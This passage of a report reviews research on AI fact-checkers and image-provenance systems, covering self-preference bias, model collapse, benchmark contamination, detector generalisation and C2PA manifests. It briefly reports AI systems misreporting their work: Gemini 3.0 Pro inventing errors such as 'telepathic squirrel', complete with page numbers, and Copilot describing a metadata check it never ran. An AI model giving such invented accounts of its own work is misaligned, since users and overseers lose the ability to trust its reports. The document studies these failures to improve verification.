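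*Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a similar result for questions about medical images. The experimenters hid which model had produced each answer and looked only at wrong answers. Every verifier was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, even after the analysis adjusted for the verifier's leniency and how convincing each model's errors were. This result is about models checking their own answers and doesn't show whether a different model from the same company would check them better.

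Sometimes another developer's mistakes are the hardest to spot. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro checked difficult mathematical arguments written by both of them and by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Both were worst at rejecting Gemini's errors. Self-preference could explain this for Gemini but not for GPT-5, which was better at catching its own errors than Gemini's. Both found the weaker Claude model's errors easier to identify.

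Judges can also prefer machine-written text in general, whether it comes from their own developer's models or another's. *AI-AI Bias*, which Laurito and colleagues published in PNAS in 2025, reported this preference. Its experiments included descriptions of scientific papers, so an AI reviewer choosing between two abstracts might favour the machine-written one, whichever company's model wrote it.

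### What a second model does catch

The case for using another developer's model is stronger when the task is checking a model's own work. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models solve problems in logic, maths and general knowledge and then check each other's solutions. They measured the gain from checking as the share of accepted answers that were correct, minus the share of all answers that were correct. If a model is right 60% of the time and the answers a verifier accepts are right 75% of the time, the gain is 15 percentage points.

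The gain was smallest when models checked themselves and largest when the verifier came from another model family. Among stronger models, verifiers were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family and slightly less likely to accept those from other families. The study counts Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as two families, so a different family does not always mean a different developer.

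Lu and colleagues may have found a clearer benefit than Gorbett and colleagues because the models in the two studies were checking different things. A model that checks its own solution can repeat the reasoning that produced the mistake, while another model may reason differently. When two models judge a statement that neither wrote, neither has that disadvantage. Asking a second chatbot about an uploaded photograph is more like judging such a statement, so the gain from changing developer may be small. Checking a chatbot's written report on the photograph is more like checking a model's solution.

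Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared same-model and different-model reviews of longer documents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 documents (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) with 150 planted errors. One review by Claude in a new session and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the errors (56.7%). Two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%).

GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of the 145 errors, almost as many as the mixed pair, which found 82. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from Google, also came from a different developer than Claude, but on its own it did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The scoring could also have favoured GPT-5.4. A program compared each review with answer notes in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English, so the program may have missed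 some of Claude's correct findings.

Song attributed 187 of the outside reviewers' 1,995 false positives to the reviewers' own training. In 136 of these, the reviewer had flagged features or tools connected with the generator as nonexistent. A verifier can make the same kind of mistake about a real event missing from its training data.

Even strong reviewers can miss most of the errors in a document. *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 test in which leading models looked for serious mistakes in 83 published papers. No model found more than 21.1% of the known mistakes, and at most 6.1% of the problems any model reported were known mistakes. The test used older models and papers written by humans, so it is weak evidence of how well today's models would review papers written by AI.

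### A reviewer that invented errors

Parekh and colleagues also ran their own small test. They planted spelling mistakes, reversed claims and absurd phrases in published academic papers, then gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro links to the papers and asked it to find the changes. It found three of six changes in single papers, 18 of 30 in groups of three and seven papers, and 4 of 144 in the largest test, which used 48 papers in groups of eight.

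In the largest test, Gemini also reported phrases that were not in any of the papers, such as "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster". These resembled the absurd phrases that had been planted, such as "dolphin choir". The false reports included page numbers and explanations, and looked just like the correct ones.

The researchers describe this as a failure at large batch sizes, but the groups of eight were barely larger than the group of seven, where Gemini had found 15 of 21 planted errors. It seems more likely that Gemini failed to open some of the papers and produced a report anyway. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell the two explanations apart, and they tested only one model, once at each scale.

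A text search could have caught the invented findings, because each one claimed that certain words appeared in a paper that did not contain them. An exact search also isn't prone to the same errors as a language model. A second verifier's objections need the same sort of check as the first verifier's approval.

### When both verifiers read the same false evidence

Most studies of correlated errors test models without web access. Two verifiers that can search the web can also make the same mistake because they read the same pages. The likelihood of this depends on how readily each model follows a page that contradicts its training.

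Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. They first asked each model about a claim several times without evidence, to see whether its answer was correct and stable. When the model was right, they showed it false evidence, which OpenAI's GPT-4o had produced by altering real evidence. When it was wrong, they showed it accurate evidence.

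DeepSeek-V3 kept 72% of its stable, correct answers when the evidence was false, while GPT-4o-mini kept 40% and Meta's small Llama 3 8B kept 30%. Given accurate evidence, the models corrected only 25% to 44% of their stable wrong answers. Only DeepSeek-V3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected wrong answers more often than they abandoned right ones.

A model's accuracy without evidence was a poor guide to how often it kept its correct answers after seeing false evidence. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had the highest initial accuracy, 88%, but kept only about half of its correct answers. DeepSeek-V3 started at 64% and kept about 70% of its correct answers. Only GPT-4o-mini came from the same developer as the model that wrote the false evidence, so the test can't show whether models are more easily misled by text from their own developer's models.

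The models also judged claims about events that happened after their training. Llama 3 8B, the easiest to mislead, did best on these, changing to the correct answer in more than 94% of cases when given the evidence. But all of these claims were true, so a model that accepted every claim would have scored perfectly. A checker that does well on recent news may therefore still be easily misled by a false page about it, and two such checkers from different companies could accept the same false page.

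### Counting one origin once

*Attacks by Content* proposes a five-step fact-checking procedure: choose which claims are worth checking, look for outside evidence, assess the reliability of each source, decide whether to believe the claim, and explain the decision to the user. The first step avoids the time and expense of looking up every statement on every page.

*Attacks by Content* tested the idea with 60 invented scenarios in which a model had to decide whether to pass on a misleading document to its user. Nineteen models each passed on between 62% and 98% of the documents. The range fell to between 3% and 77% with a sentence refuting the document, 0% to 50% with a warning about the source, and 0% to 32% with both.

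Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus had drafted the scenarios, yet the two Claude models in the test relayed the fewest documents without help. Sharing a developer with the writer evidently didn't make them more trusting, though they may have been more cautious in general. All the documents were misleading, so the test doesn't measure how often the warnings would make a model reject something true. The models were also given the refutations. In practice they would have to search for them, and the results might include more pages from the same false story.

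Examining each source's reliability might not solve that problem, because several respectable sites can repeat one mistaken report. To address this, the fact-checking system GauntletScore counts evidence with a shared origin only once. It starts at even odds that a claim is true and adjusts the odds by a limited amount for each piece of evidence.

In the invented flood example, D's verifier found three pages. Suppose the odds of the flood start even and each page, taken alone, would triple them. If the verifier treats the pages as independent, the odds become 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. If it counts them as one source, the odds are 3 to 1, or 75%. Even 75% is far too high for a flood that never happened, because counting the pages as one source corrects the number of sources but doesn't reveal that the source is a generated picture.

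GauntletScore's benchmark result provides very little evidence about this rule, because each claim came with a single source text and Hobbs and Hinson had switched off web search and the weighing of several sources. The result does test the combination of three models from different providers. The system beat two of its models used alone by about two percentage points. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it scored 80.0% and the third model alone scored 79.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

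The combined system counts evidence against a claim only when two models agree, so it wrongly rejected fewer supported claims than its strongest member, the third model, but also caught fewer unsupported ones. When the first two models both confidently found a claim supported, which happened for 20% of claims, they were right 98.7% of the time. That is much more accurate than the unanimous verdicts in Kohli's test, but here the models had a source text to check each claim against, and 78% of the benchmark's claims were supported anyway.

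Hobbs and Hinson do not explain how the system recognises that two sources share an origin, and they keep its code and rules private. A shared origin is easy to recognise when one page links to another or copies its sentences, but in the flood example the article cites nothing and the community page uses new wording. A verifier that can't tell where the pages came from could report a probability between 75%, if they count as one source, and 96%, if they count as three.

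Shared mistakes can help to trace an origin. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title in 16 papers and traced it to a single website's citation button, because 16 people were unlikely to have invented it separately. This reasoning is weaker for model-written text, because models often choose the same wrong answer without copying it from each other. A repeated mistake should count as roughly one source whether it was copied or made separately, but if models made it separately, there may be no original page for a fact-checker to find.

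## Contaminated training data and contaminated tests of verifiers

Two models can make the same mistake separately because they learned from the same text, and AI models write a growing share of that text. Contamination can therefore affect a verifier before any user gives it something to check. Contaminated training data changes what the verifier learns, and contaminated tests change how good it appears to be.

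### A die that loses a face

Model collapse is the gradual loss of variety and accuracy when models train on the output of earlier models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described it in 2024. Rare material disappears first and quality declines afterwards, according to the summary of the early work in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (Liu and Han, 2026).

For example, suppose the real data are six rolls of a die in which each face came up once. A model that learns from them gives every face a one-in-six chance. It then generates six rolls: 2, 5, 3, 3, 6 and 1. A second model that trains only on those rolls gives 3 a one-in-three chance and 4 no chance. It will never produce a 4, and neither will any model that trains only on its output. Other faces can disappear in later rounds, until only one is left.

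Six rolls of a fair die include all six faces only 1.5% of the time, so losing a face is the normal result. Larger samples protect common outcomes better than rare ones. Sixty rolls will almost certainly include a face with a one-in-six chance, but they will miss a face with a 1% chance 55% of the time. In a language model, the rare outcomes include obscure facts and unusual phrasing. *ForTIFAI* (2025) explains that the usual ways of generating text make the loss worse because they favour likely words.

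Keeping the real data prevents the worst of this. If the second model trains on the six real rolls as well as the six generated ones, 4 still has a one-in-twelve chance, so it may become rarer but can't vanish. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that errors stop growing at a fairly low level when each generation adds to the existing data instead of replacing it.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reports a more pessimistic result: harm persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks to almost nothing. The two findings are compatible because the pessimistic one is that a mixed training set does worse than an equally large set of real data, while the optimistic one concerns whether the damage keeps growing. *Position* (2025), which argues that "model collapse" now has several different meanings, notes that the error stays bounded when data accumulates, even though the real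 share of the pool falls towards zero.

Most of these experiments follow one model, but Liu and Han had eight small open models from six organisations write into a shared pool and retrain on it for five rounds, each time from their original weights. Common function words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words, and all eight models drifted in the same direction. Even when Microsoft's Phi-2 wrote 90% of the pool, the other models did not end up closer to its style. Filling half the pool with human text slowed the drift, so that after five rounds the models were 1.7 rounds behind a comparable run. The experiment measured style, so it doesn't show how many facts a verifier would lose.

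### What a verifier inherits from its teacher

Developers also deliberately train models on other models' output. Hobbs and Hinson list several small checkers, starting with MiniCheck, trained on synthetic examples of supported and unsupported claims. MiniCheck matched OpenAI's much larger GPT-4 at checking a claim against a document.

A student model can learn the mistakes of its teacher, the model that writes its training examples. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) describes an advice model trained on answers by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. In a sample of 40 of those answers, 11 (27.5%) contained a clear factual error, often an invented minimum score or a statistic attributed to a real organisation. Because the sample was small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 43%, and nobody checked the marks, which were given by an AI judge. Gemini 1.0 Pro is also an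 old model. *It's All Training* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to base each synthetic example on a real Wikipedia passage.

*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B as a verifier that checks each step of another model's reasoning against a set of passages. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote the flawed examples by inserting errors into sound reasoning. It also screened three public question sets and found no chain of evidence leading to the official answer for 3% to 14% of the questions, depending on the set. The researchers excluded those questions from the verifier's training. The public benchmarks could have taught the verifier errors, and a model from another developer helped reduce that risk.

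The finished verifier raised the accuracy of the models it checked by 8.8 percentage points on average. Because gpt-oss-120b both taught the verifier and graded the answers, its grades might have been biased in the verifier's favour. But exact matches with the official answers, which need no judge, rose by 9.1 points. The gain could still be smaller on questions that gpt-oss-120b had not screened.

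A verifier trained on errors from one developer's models can often detect errors from another's. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained detectors on peer reviews into which Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had inserted false statements. The detectors' scores barely changed when models from Mistral and Meta inserted the false statements instead. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar results for a detector trained only on GPT-4o-mini's output and tested on text by Claude and Qwen models.

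Natural errors are harder to detect without raising many false alarms. In 1,161 real peer reviews, one *HalluPeer* detector found all 20 genuine errors, but its false-positive rate was 22.1%. If that rate is per review, an editor would have to check about 250 false alarms to find the 20 errors. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, warn against comparing scores on synthetic and natural errors for similar reasons. Including some real examples in training may help. *SynClaimEval* (2025) found that a Llama model verified claims better after training on a mixture of synthetic and human-labelled examples than on either alone.

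### Recalling the verdict

A fact-checking benchmark usually consists of claims and verdicts from published fact checks. If a model was trained on those fact checks, it can recall the verdicts instead of finding and weighing evidence. Its score will then overstate how well it would handle a claim that nobody has checked. Some test makers try to prevent this by using only claims published after the model's knowledge cut-off, the date when its training data end.

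He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, examined how well that works. They collected 901 claims published in the last three months of 2025 and compared them with 491 from AVeriTeC, a standard benchmark whose newest claim dates from October 2020. For each claim, a model wrote a fact-checking article from memory. GPT-4o-mini then extracted the pieces of evidence from that article and from the human one, and a program paired them one to one to make the total similarity as high as possible:

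contamination score = total similarity of the best pairing / number of pieces in the human article

If the human article has four pieces of evidence and the model's article matches three of them with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 2.4/4, or 0.6. The researchers used two measures of similarity in meaning, each with a threshold of 0.6, and one of similarity in wording, with a threshold of 0.25. In the table, a flagged claim is one that passed all three thresholds.

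The newer claims had lower average scores than AVeriTeC's for every model, but many were still flagged. The researchers then let each model search the web and give verdicts. They measured the results with macro-F1, which weights each type of verdict equally, so a model can't do well just by choosing the most common one.

| Model (developer) | New claims flagged | Macro-F1 on flagged claims | Macro-F1 on the rest |
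|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 17.1% | 57.7% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 23.0% | 56.4% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro (Google) | 22.9% | 61.1% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash (Google) | 20.1% | 61.2% | 49.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 20.3% | 54.8% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (Alibaba) | 29.3% | 57.5% | 47.2% |

Every model did better on the flagged claims than on the rest, although the differences for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 could be due to chance. Gemini 3.0 Flash ranked first on the flagged claims, and GPT-5.2 ranked first on the rest.

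Leaked fact checks probably explain few of these flags. GPT-4o-mini had more flagged claims than GPT-5.2, even though its knowledge ends in October 2023, two years before the claims appeared, and GPT-5.2's runs to August 2025. He and colleagues found that many "new" claims depend on old facts. One, published in December 2025, concerned an English town that had cancelled its fireworks in 2022 to avoid disturbing a walrus. Another said that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028, which a model could reject by combining his birth year with the minimum age for senators.

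A user benefits from a correct answer whether the verifier remembers it or finds it by searching. Remembering such facts becomes a problem when the score is used to predict performance on breaking news. The gap of up to 11 points may also overstate the effect of memory, because claims that well-known facts can settle may simply be easier. The researchers found the two groups of claims similar in topic and style, but that doesn't rule out a difference in difficulty.

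Memory can also help a model search by guiding what it looks for. Qwen3.5 changed the direction of its search an average of 0.89 times per flagged claim and 1.24 times per unflagged claim.

For the strictest test, He and colleagues kept only the 154 claims that none of the measures flagged for any model. Every model scored below 56% on macro-F1. Fact-checkers had refuted 68% of these claims, so a program that rejected every claim would have been more accurate than the most accurate model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, which got 63.6% right. With so few claims, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

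### Images from unfamiliar generators

A classifier trained on one generator's images may learn traces specific to that generator. It can then score well on a test made with the same generator but fail on images from another.

*SciFigDetect* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of this across developers. It used Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT-image-1.5 to make synthetic versions of figures from scientific papers, then trained nine detectors on figures from one company's model and tested them on figures from both. *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used images from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested detectors and chatbot models on about 21,700 images posted on X between 2023 and 2025, half of them AI-generated.

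| Detector | Familiar or older images | Unfamiliar or newer images |
|---|---|---|
| Nine detectors trained on Google's figures (Hu and colleagues) | 83.3% of Google's detected | 48.7% of OpenAI's detected |
| The same nine trained on OpenAI's figures (Hu and colleagues) | 87.5% of OpenAI's detected | 26.1% of Google's detected |
| Most accurate detector after retraining (Ding and colleagues) | 88.5% of all images judged correctly | 69.8% and 68.3% on two other collections |
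| RINE, a specialised detector (Chrysidis and colleagues) | 74.7% of fakes detected, early 2023 | 39.3%, late 2025 |
| Gemma 3, a general model from Google (Chrysidis and colleagues) | 82.2% of fakes detected, early 2023 | 62.2%, late 2025 |

When Hu and colleagues' best detector was trained on both companies' figures, the gap largely closed, and it detected 95.8% of OpenAI's figures and 92.6% of Google's. The gap could reappear with figures from a third company's generator.

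Before retraining, most of the 15 published detectors that Ding and colleagues tested did little better than guessing, and several detected no more than 0.2% of the fakes. The 88.5% in the table comes from a test with the same 26 generators as the training data. On one of the other collections, a retrained detector called LTD detected 94% of the fakes but also misclassified about 90% of the real images as fake. Some of the drop between collections therefore comes from unfamiliar real images rather than new generators.

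The decline on X is harder to interpret. Chrysidis and colleagues note that the chatbot models may have seen some of the images in training. If the models had seen more of the older images, their early scores would be inflated, which would account for part of the decline. The labels also depend partly on the models being tested. Gemma 3 helped sort the images into real and AI-generated, using notes X users had written about them, and was then tested on those images. Some of the notes cited Grok's or ChatGPT's opinion as evidence, and Grok was also tested. A manual check agreed with more than 90% of the image labels, so these problems are unlikely to explain a drop of 20 points or more.

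Newer detector designs do better on images from unfamiliar generators. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) presents a detector built without any generated images. On 19 generators released after its underlying vision model, it reached an AUC of 94.1%, compared with 85.5% for a rival trained on fakes. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random real image, so guessing would yield 50%. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou et al., 2026) reports an average AUC of 97.4% on 14 unseen generators. But AUC measures only how well a detector ranks images. Classifying an image as real or fake also requires a cut-off score, and one chosen using older generators' images may miss many newer fakes.

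Outsiders usually can't tell which generators' output was in a commercial chatbot model's training data. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 correctly labelled over 99% of real crisis videos but only 2.9% to 4.4% of AI-made ones. The low detection rate could be due to unfamiliar generators or to a general tendency to label videos as real.

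### Which scores to trust

Scores on old fact-checking benchmarks such as AVeriTeC are poor evidence of how a verifier will handle today's rumours. Near-perfect scores on old image benchmarks are similarly poor evidence of how a detector will perform in everyday use. *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that most recent detectors do well on GenImage, a widely used collection, but that most of the methods it compares score only 46% to 75% on images from everyday use. Memorised facts are less likely to have inflated GauntletScore's 79.5%, because each claim came with a source text. But anyone can download that benchmark's labels, so GauntletScore's models could have been trained on them.

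Full Fact's trial was better designed in one respect, because its reporters questioned the chatbots before the fact checks appeared. A test run after publication can imitate this by blocking the fact check and everything that repeats it. Using claims newer than the model also helps, but the walrus example shows why a claim's date is not enough. Testers should first ask the model for a verdict without search, then report results separately for the claims it already gets right.

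The strongest test of an image verifier excludes every generator from at least one developer from the training data and includes real images from a new source. The receipt study and the document benchmark use recent generators, so they give a more realistic picture of chatbot models than GenImage does. They will become less useful once later models train on their published images, so test makers need to keep some images private or keep making new ones.

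## Signed provenance records and what they establish

A detector that judges pictures by their appearance can fail when a new generator comes out. A signed provenance record avoids this problem. The company that makes a file signs a statement of how it was made, and any other company's verifier can check the signature without earlier examples of that generator's pictures. The leading format is the C2PA manifest, developed by the industry coalition C2PA. Version 2.3 of its specification is dated 5 January 2026 (C2PA, 2026).

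### Building a manifest

Take the picture of a flooded market street that developer A's model made. Software called a claim generator prepares its manifest in four steps:

1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the file, such as the name of the model that generated the picture and the date. Other files may have assertions about the author, the camera or later edits.
2. It computes a hash, a short string of bits that depends on the whole picture. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits. Changing one pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The hash joins the assertions and ties them to this picture.
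3. It lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with A's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but making one requires the private key.
4. It adds a certificate showing whom the public key belongs to, and puts the manifest in the file.

The certificate is essential because anyone can create a key pair and claim to be A. C2PA's *Content Credentials* explains that trust in a manifest depends on the signer's identity. A certificate authority checks the applicant and issues the certificate, and C2PA publishes a trust list of authorities. Any organisation that runs an authority and meets the coalition's certificate policy can join the list, according to C2PA (2025). A second list covers time-stamp authorities, which record when someone signed a file. Certificates expire, so a verifier checking an old file needs the time-stamp to tell whether the certificate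 was valid when the file was signed.

Since 2025 C2PA has also run a conformance programme for products that write manifests, products that check them, and certificate authorities. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* describes two assurance levels, based on how well a product protects its signing process. A verifier can read the level in the signing certificate. A higher level means more confidence that the product is working as its maker intended. Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach the higher level, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*.

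A higher level does not necessarily mean that a record is more trustworthy. Level 2 requires dedicated hardware to protect the key. *A Guide to Content Authenticity Solutions*, from a company that sells certificates, recommends level 2 for cameras and phones and puts AI services and cloud platforms at level 1. But Young and colleagues, whose Microsoft report is the main security study of these records, consider signing in a well-run data centre the most secure arrangement.

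Before the conformance programme, products relied on an interim trust list, which C2PA froze on 1 January 2026. Files signed with certificates trusted under that list, while those certificates were valid, still pass validation under the older rules. C2PA encourages checking tools to show users which set of rules applied.

### Checking A's picture

Suppose developer D's verifier receives A's original file instead of a screenshot. It finds the manifest, checks the signature with the public key, and confirms that the certificate comes from an authority on the trust list. It then computes the picture's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest.

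If all of this succeeds, D knows that A signed these assertions and that the picture has not changed since. The signed record is also good evidence of the picture's origin, because A was describing its own model's output and had little reason to call a real photograph AI-generated, but it is not evidence that a flood took place.

Some assertions in a signed provenance record deserve less trust than others. Someone can sign an old photograph years later and add a wrong place or date. The signature will be valid, but the place and date will be only as reliable as a caption from the same person. A camera can also sign an accurate record of a staged scene.

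A failed check is also ambiguous, because the hashes won't match whether someone tampered with the picture or merely resized it. Editing software that supports C2PA avoids this ambiguity by adding a new manifest, with a new hash, that refers to the earlier one. A verifier then checks the hash in the last manifest, called the active manifest, and can read the earlier ones as the file's history.

### Sixty combinations and two routes

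Manifests are easy to lose, so Young and colleagues studied what a checker could conclude if a developer also used an invisible watermark and a fingerprint. In their scenario, the developer generates and signs the file in a secure data centre and stores a copy of the manifest on a server. A checker can find that copy using either an identification number in the watermark or the fingerprint, which is an approximate description of the picture computed from its content.

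The researchers listed 60 combinations of results that could follow from attacks or ordinary errors, such as a database that fails to respond. They rated 20 of them high-confidence. The table counts their ratings by the state of the manifest in the file.

| Manifest in the file | High confidence | Low | Lowest | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, hash matches | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Present, hash does not match | 2 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
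| Absent | 2 | 5 | 9 | 6 |

The table lists types of outcome, so it does not mean that a third of files will get a confident result. Young and colleagues expect most files to get no result until more companies use C2PA.

The 16 high-confidence combinations in the top row all rely on the manifest in the file. The other four rely on the watermark, which the checker uses to find the stored manifest. The checker then compares the stored hash with the picture's hash. In two of these four, the file also contains a manifest that doesn't match the picture, perhaps because someone replaced the original.

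Both routes require an exact copy of the picture. The watermark route therefore helps when a website has removed the manifest but left the picture untouched. It doesn't give a confident result for the flood screenshot, which is a new file with a different hash. Even if A's watermark survived and led to A's manifest, Young and colleagues would rate the result low because the picture may have changed since A signed it. The watermark would still be D's best clue that the picture came from A's model.

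Young and colleagues say that for files Microsoft generated and signed online, a high-confidence result also means the assertions are accurate. This is a reasonable claim about Microsoft's own systems, but outsiders have to take the word of the company, which also co-founded C2PA.

The checks run in order and stop once a manifest proves valid, so they could miss conflicting evidence. In one of the 20 combinations, the manifest is valid, but there is no readable watermark and the fingerprint leads to the record of a different version of the picture. A harmless edit could cause this, but so could someone altering a synthetic picture and signing it again with a false history. A careful verifier would run the remaining checks even when the manifest is valid.

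### Why a fingerprint match is not enough

A simple fingerprinting method might divide a picture into 64 squares and record whether each is lighter or darker than average. Two pictures match if few of the 64 values differ. The method still works after a picture is resized or compressed, and it doesn't require adding a mark to the picture. But changing the town's name on a shop sign in the flood picture might leave all 64 values the same while making the picture appear to show a different place.

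Unrelated pictures can also have the same fingerprint, and an attacker can alter a picture to produce a false match. Real systems use more detailed fingerprints, which reduce these errors but require more computation and storage. Young and colleagues therefore want a person to review possible matches. They recommend fingerprints for forensic work and note that fingerprints are already an established way to find known illegal images and trace leaks.

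Their table is stricter than this argument requires. In some combinations, the fingerprint leads to a stored manifest whose exact hash matches the file, yet they rate the result "lowest". An exact match should prove the same thing whether a watermark or a fingerprint led to the record. Their only explanation is that the result depends on how detailed the fingerprints are.

### Real made to look synthetic, and synthetic made to look real

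A reversal attack causes authentic material to be identified as synthetic, or synthetic material as authentic. Young and colleagues describe one that requires no forgery. Someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a real news photograph, such as tidying a patch of background. The tool correctly records that AI modified the picture. If a website then reduces this record to an "AI" label, the label appears to confirm that the event never happened.

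The rumours that the photographs of sleeping National Guard members and of the graves in Minab were fake spread without any such label. If the photographs had carried one, the people spreading the rumours could have cited a genuine technical result.

The proposed remedy is to show which part of the picture changed, ideally beside a small image of the original. A viewer could then see that the edit affected a corner of the floor and not the people lying on it. This would require websites to keep the full manifest. Young and colleagues also suggest that photographers sign their pictures from the start and store the manifests where others can look them up. If someone later signed a copy as AI-made, anyone checking it could find the earlier record.

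In the opposite attack, a synthetic picture carries a signed record falsely stating that a camera took it. The attacker needs a certificate that checkers trust, such as a stolen one. The signature and hash are correct, so even a strict checker may accept the file. C2PA can withdraw the certificate and update its lists, but only after someone discovers the theft, and by then a picture made for an election or a battle may already have caused harm.

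Young and colleagues point out that the most accurate AI-content classifiers can do the most harm when they fail, because people trust them. The same applies to a high-confidence provenance result based on a stolen certificate.

A third attack uses the unsigned metadata that cameras have long added to files. Anyone can change the date to make an old disaster look current. A checker that reads only signed records would ignore the false date, and cameras that sign their records would give it a more reliable one.

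### Offline devices and plain text

The owner of an ordinary computer can change any program on it, including one that writes manifests. Hardware can stop someone from copying a signing key but does much less to stop an unauthorised program from using it. Such a program could sign false assertions or leave AI edits out of the record. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline device cannot provide high-confidence results.

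One recommendation is to run the signing program in a secure enclave, a protected area of the processor that the device's owner can't access. Phones are closest to supporting this, since Android and iOS already isolate programs and can detect whether someone has removed the built-in restrictions. Personal computers are harder because most applications would need substantial redesign. Cameras vary, but some professional models include secure chips.

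Signing everything in a data centre wouldn't work for a person filming an atrocity during an internet shutdown, because they couldn't connect to one. Young and colleagues therefore want secure signing to become widely available on ordinary devices, with the assurance level showing checkers how well each device protects the process.

Plain text has no place to store a manifest. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) requires the companies that sign it to watermark text longer than 200 tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. The code describes text watermarks as less reliable and lets companies restrict access to their detectors to verified experts, including journalists and researchers. Even if developer B had watermarked its article about the flood, D's chatbot might not have been able to check for the watermark.

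### What happens after posting

Several tests have checked what social media platforms do with these records. The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had a manifest naming OpenAI, and posted it on eight platforms. None kept the manifest or let users see it, and only YouTube showed any sign that the video was AI-made, according to the newspaper's report as reposted by the AI Incident Database.

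In a larger test in October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169, about a third. Indicator tested them again in March 2026 with more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Its *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

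Some of the failures occurred when one company's platform did not recognise another company's marks. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models. But LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some Meta AI images that Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised. Meta had marked these images with an IPTC metadata field. Indicator found that Meta did not seem to be adding C2PA manifests to output from its meta.ai site, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee.

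Indicator's figures count labels, which are less useful to a verifier than manifests. A platform can read a manifest, show a label and then discard the manifest, so someone who downloads the picture and uploads it to a chatbot will no longer have the manifest. A label can also depend on whether the uploader discloses AI use. When Young and colleagues posted an image with a manifest in February 2026, LinkedIn automatically displayed an icon for it, but the labels they show from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube appeared after the user chose to disclose AI use.

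Even an intact manifest helps only if the verifier reads it. The manifest is stored alongside the picture data, so a model that receives only the picture can't see it. A chatbot needs a separate program to open and validate the manifest. In NewsGuard's test, Grok and ChatGPT each failed to identify some of the original Sora videos. If those videos had manifests like the Washington Post's, this is indirect evidence that neither chatbot validated all of them, because validation would have identified every video.

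A chatbot's own account of its checks can't establish whether it used a picture's manifest, since Copilot described a metadata check it hadn't performed. A better test would be to upload the same picture with and without its manifest and compare the chatbot's verdicts.

### Marking duties in Europe and California

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to ensure, as far as technically feasible, that AI-generated audio, images, video and text are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus, gives providers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply. Material generated before 2 August does not need to be labelled retroactively, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me*.

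The code of practice sets out technical steps for meeting this duty. By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed it, 103 of them for the section on providers, according to the European Commission. Signing is voluntary and does not prove compliance. For images, audio and video, signatories must generally use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique yet meets all the Act's requirements. A company cannot rely on fingerprints or logs alone. IPTC considers C2PA the only technology that fits the code's description of signed metadata.

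Signatories must also try to keep existing metadata when their systems turn a marked file into something new. If someone had given A's original picture to B's model and asked for a brighter version, B would have had to try to preserve A's record.

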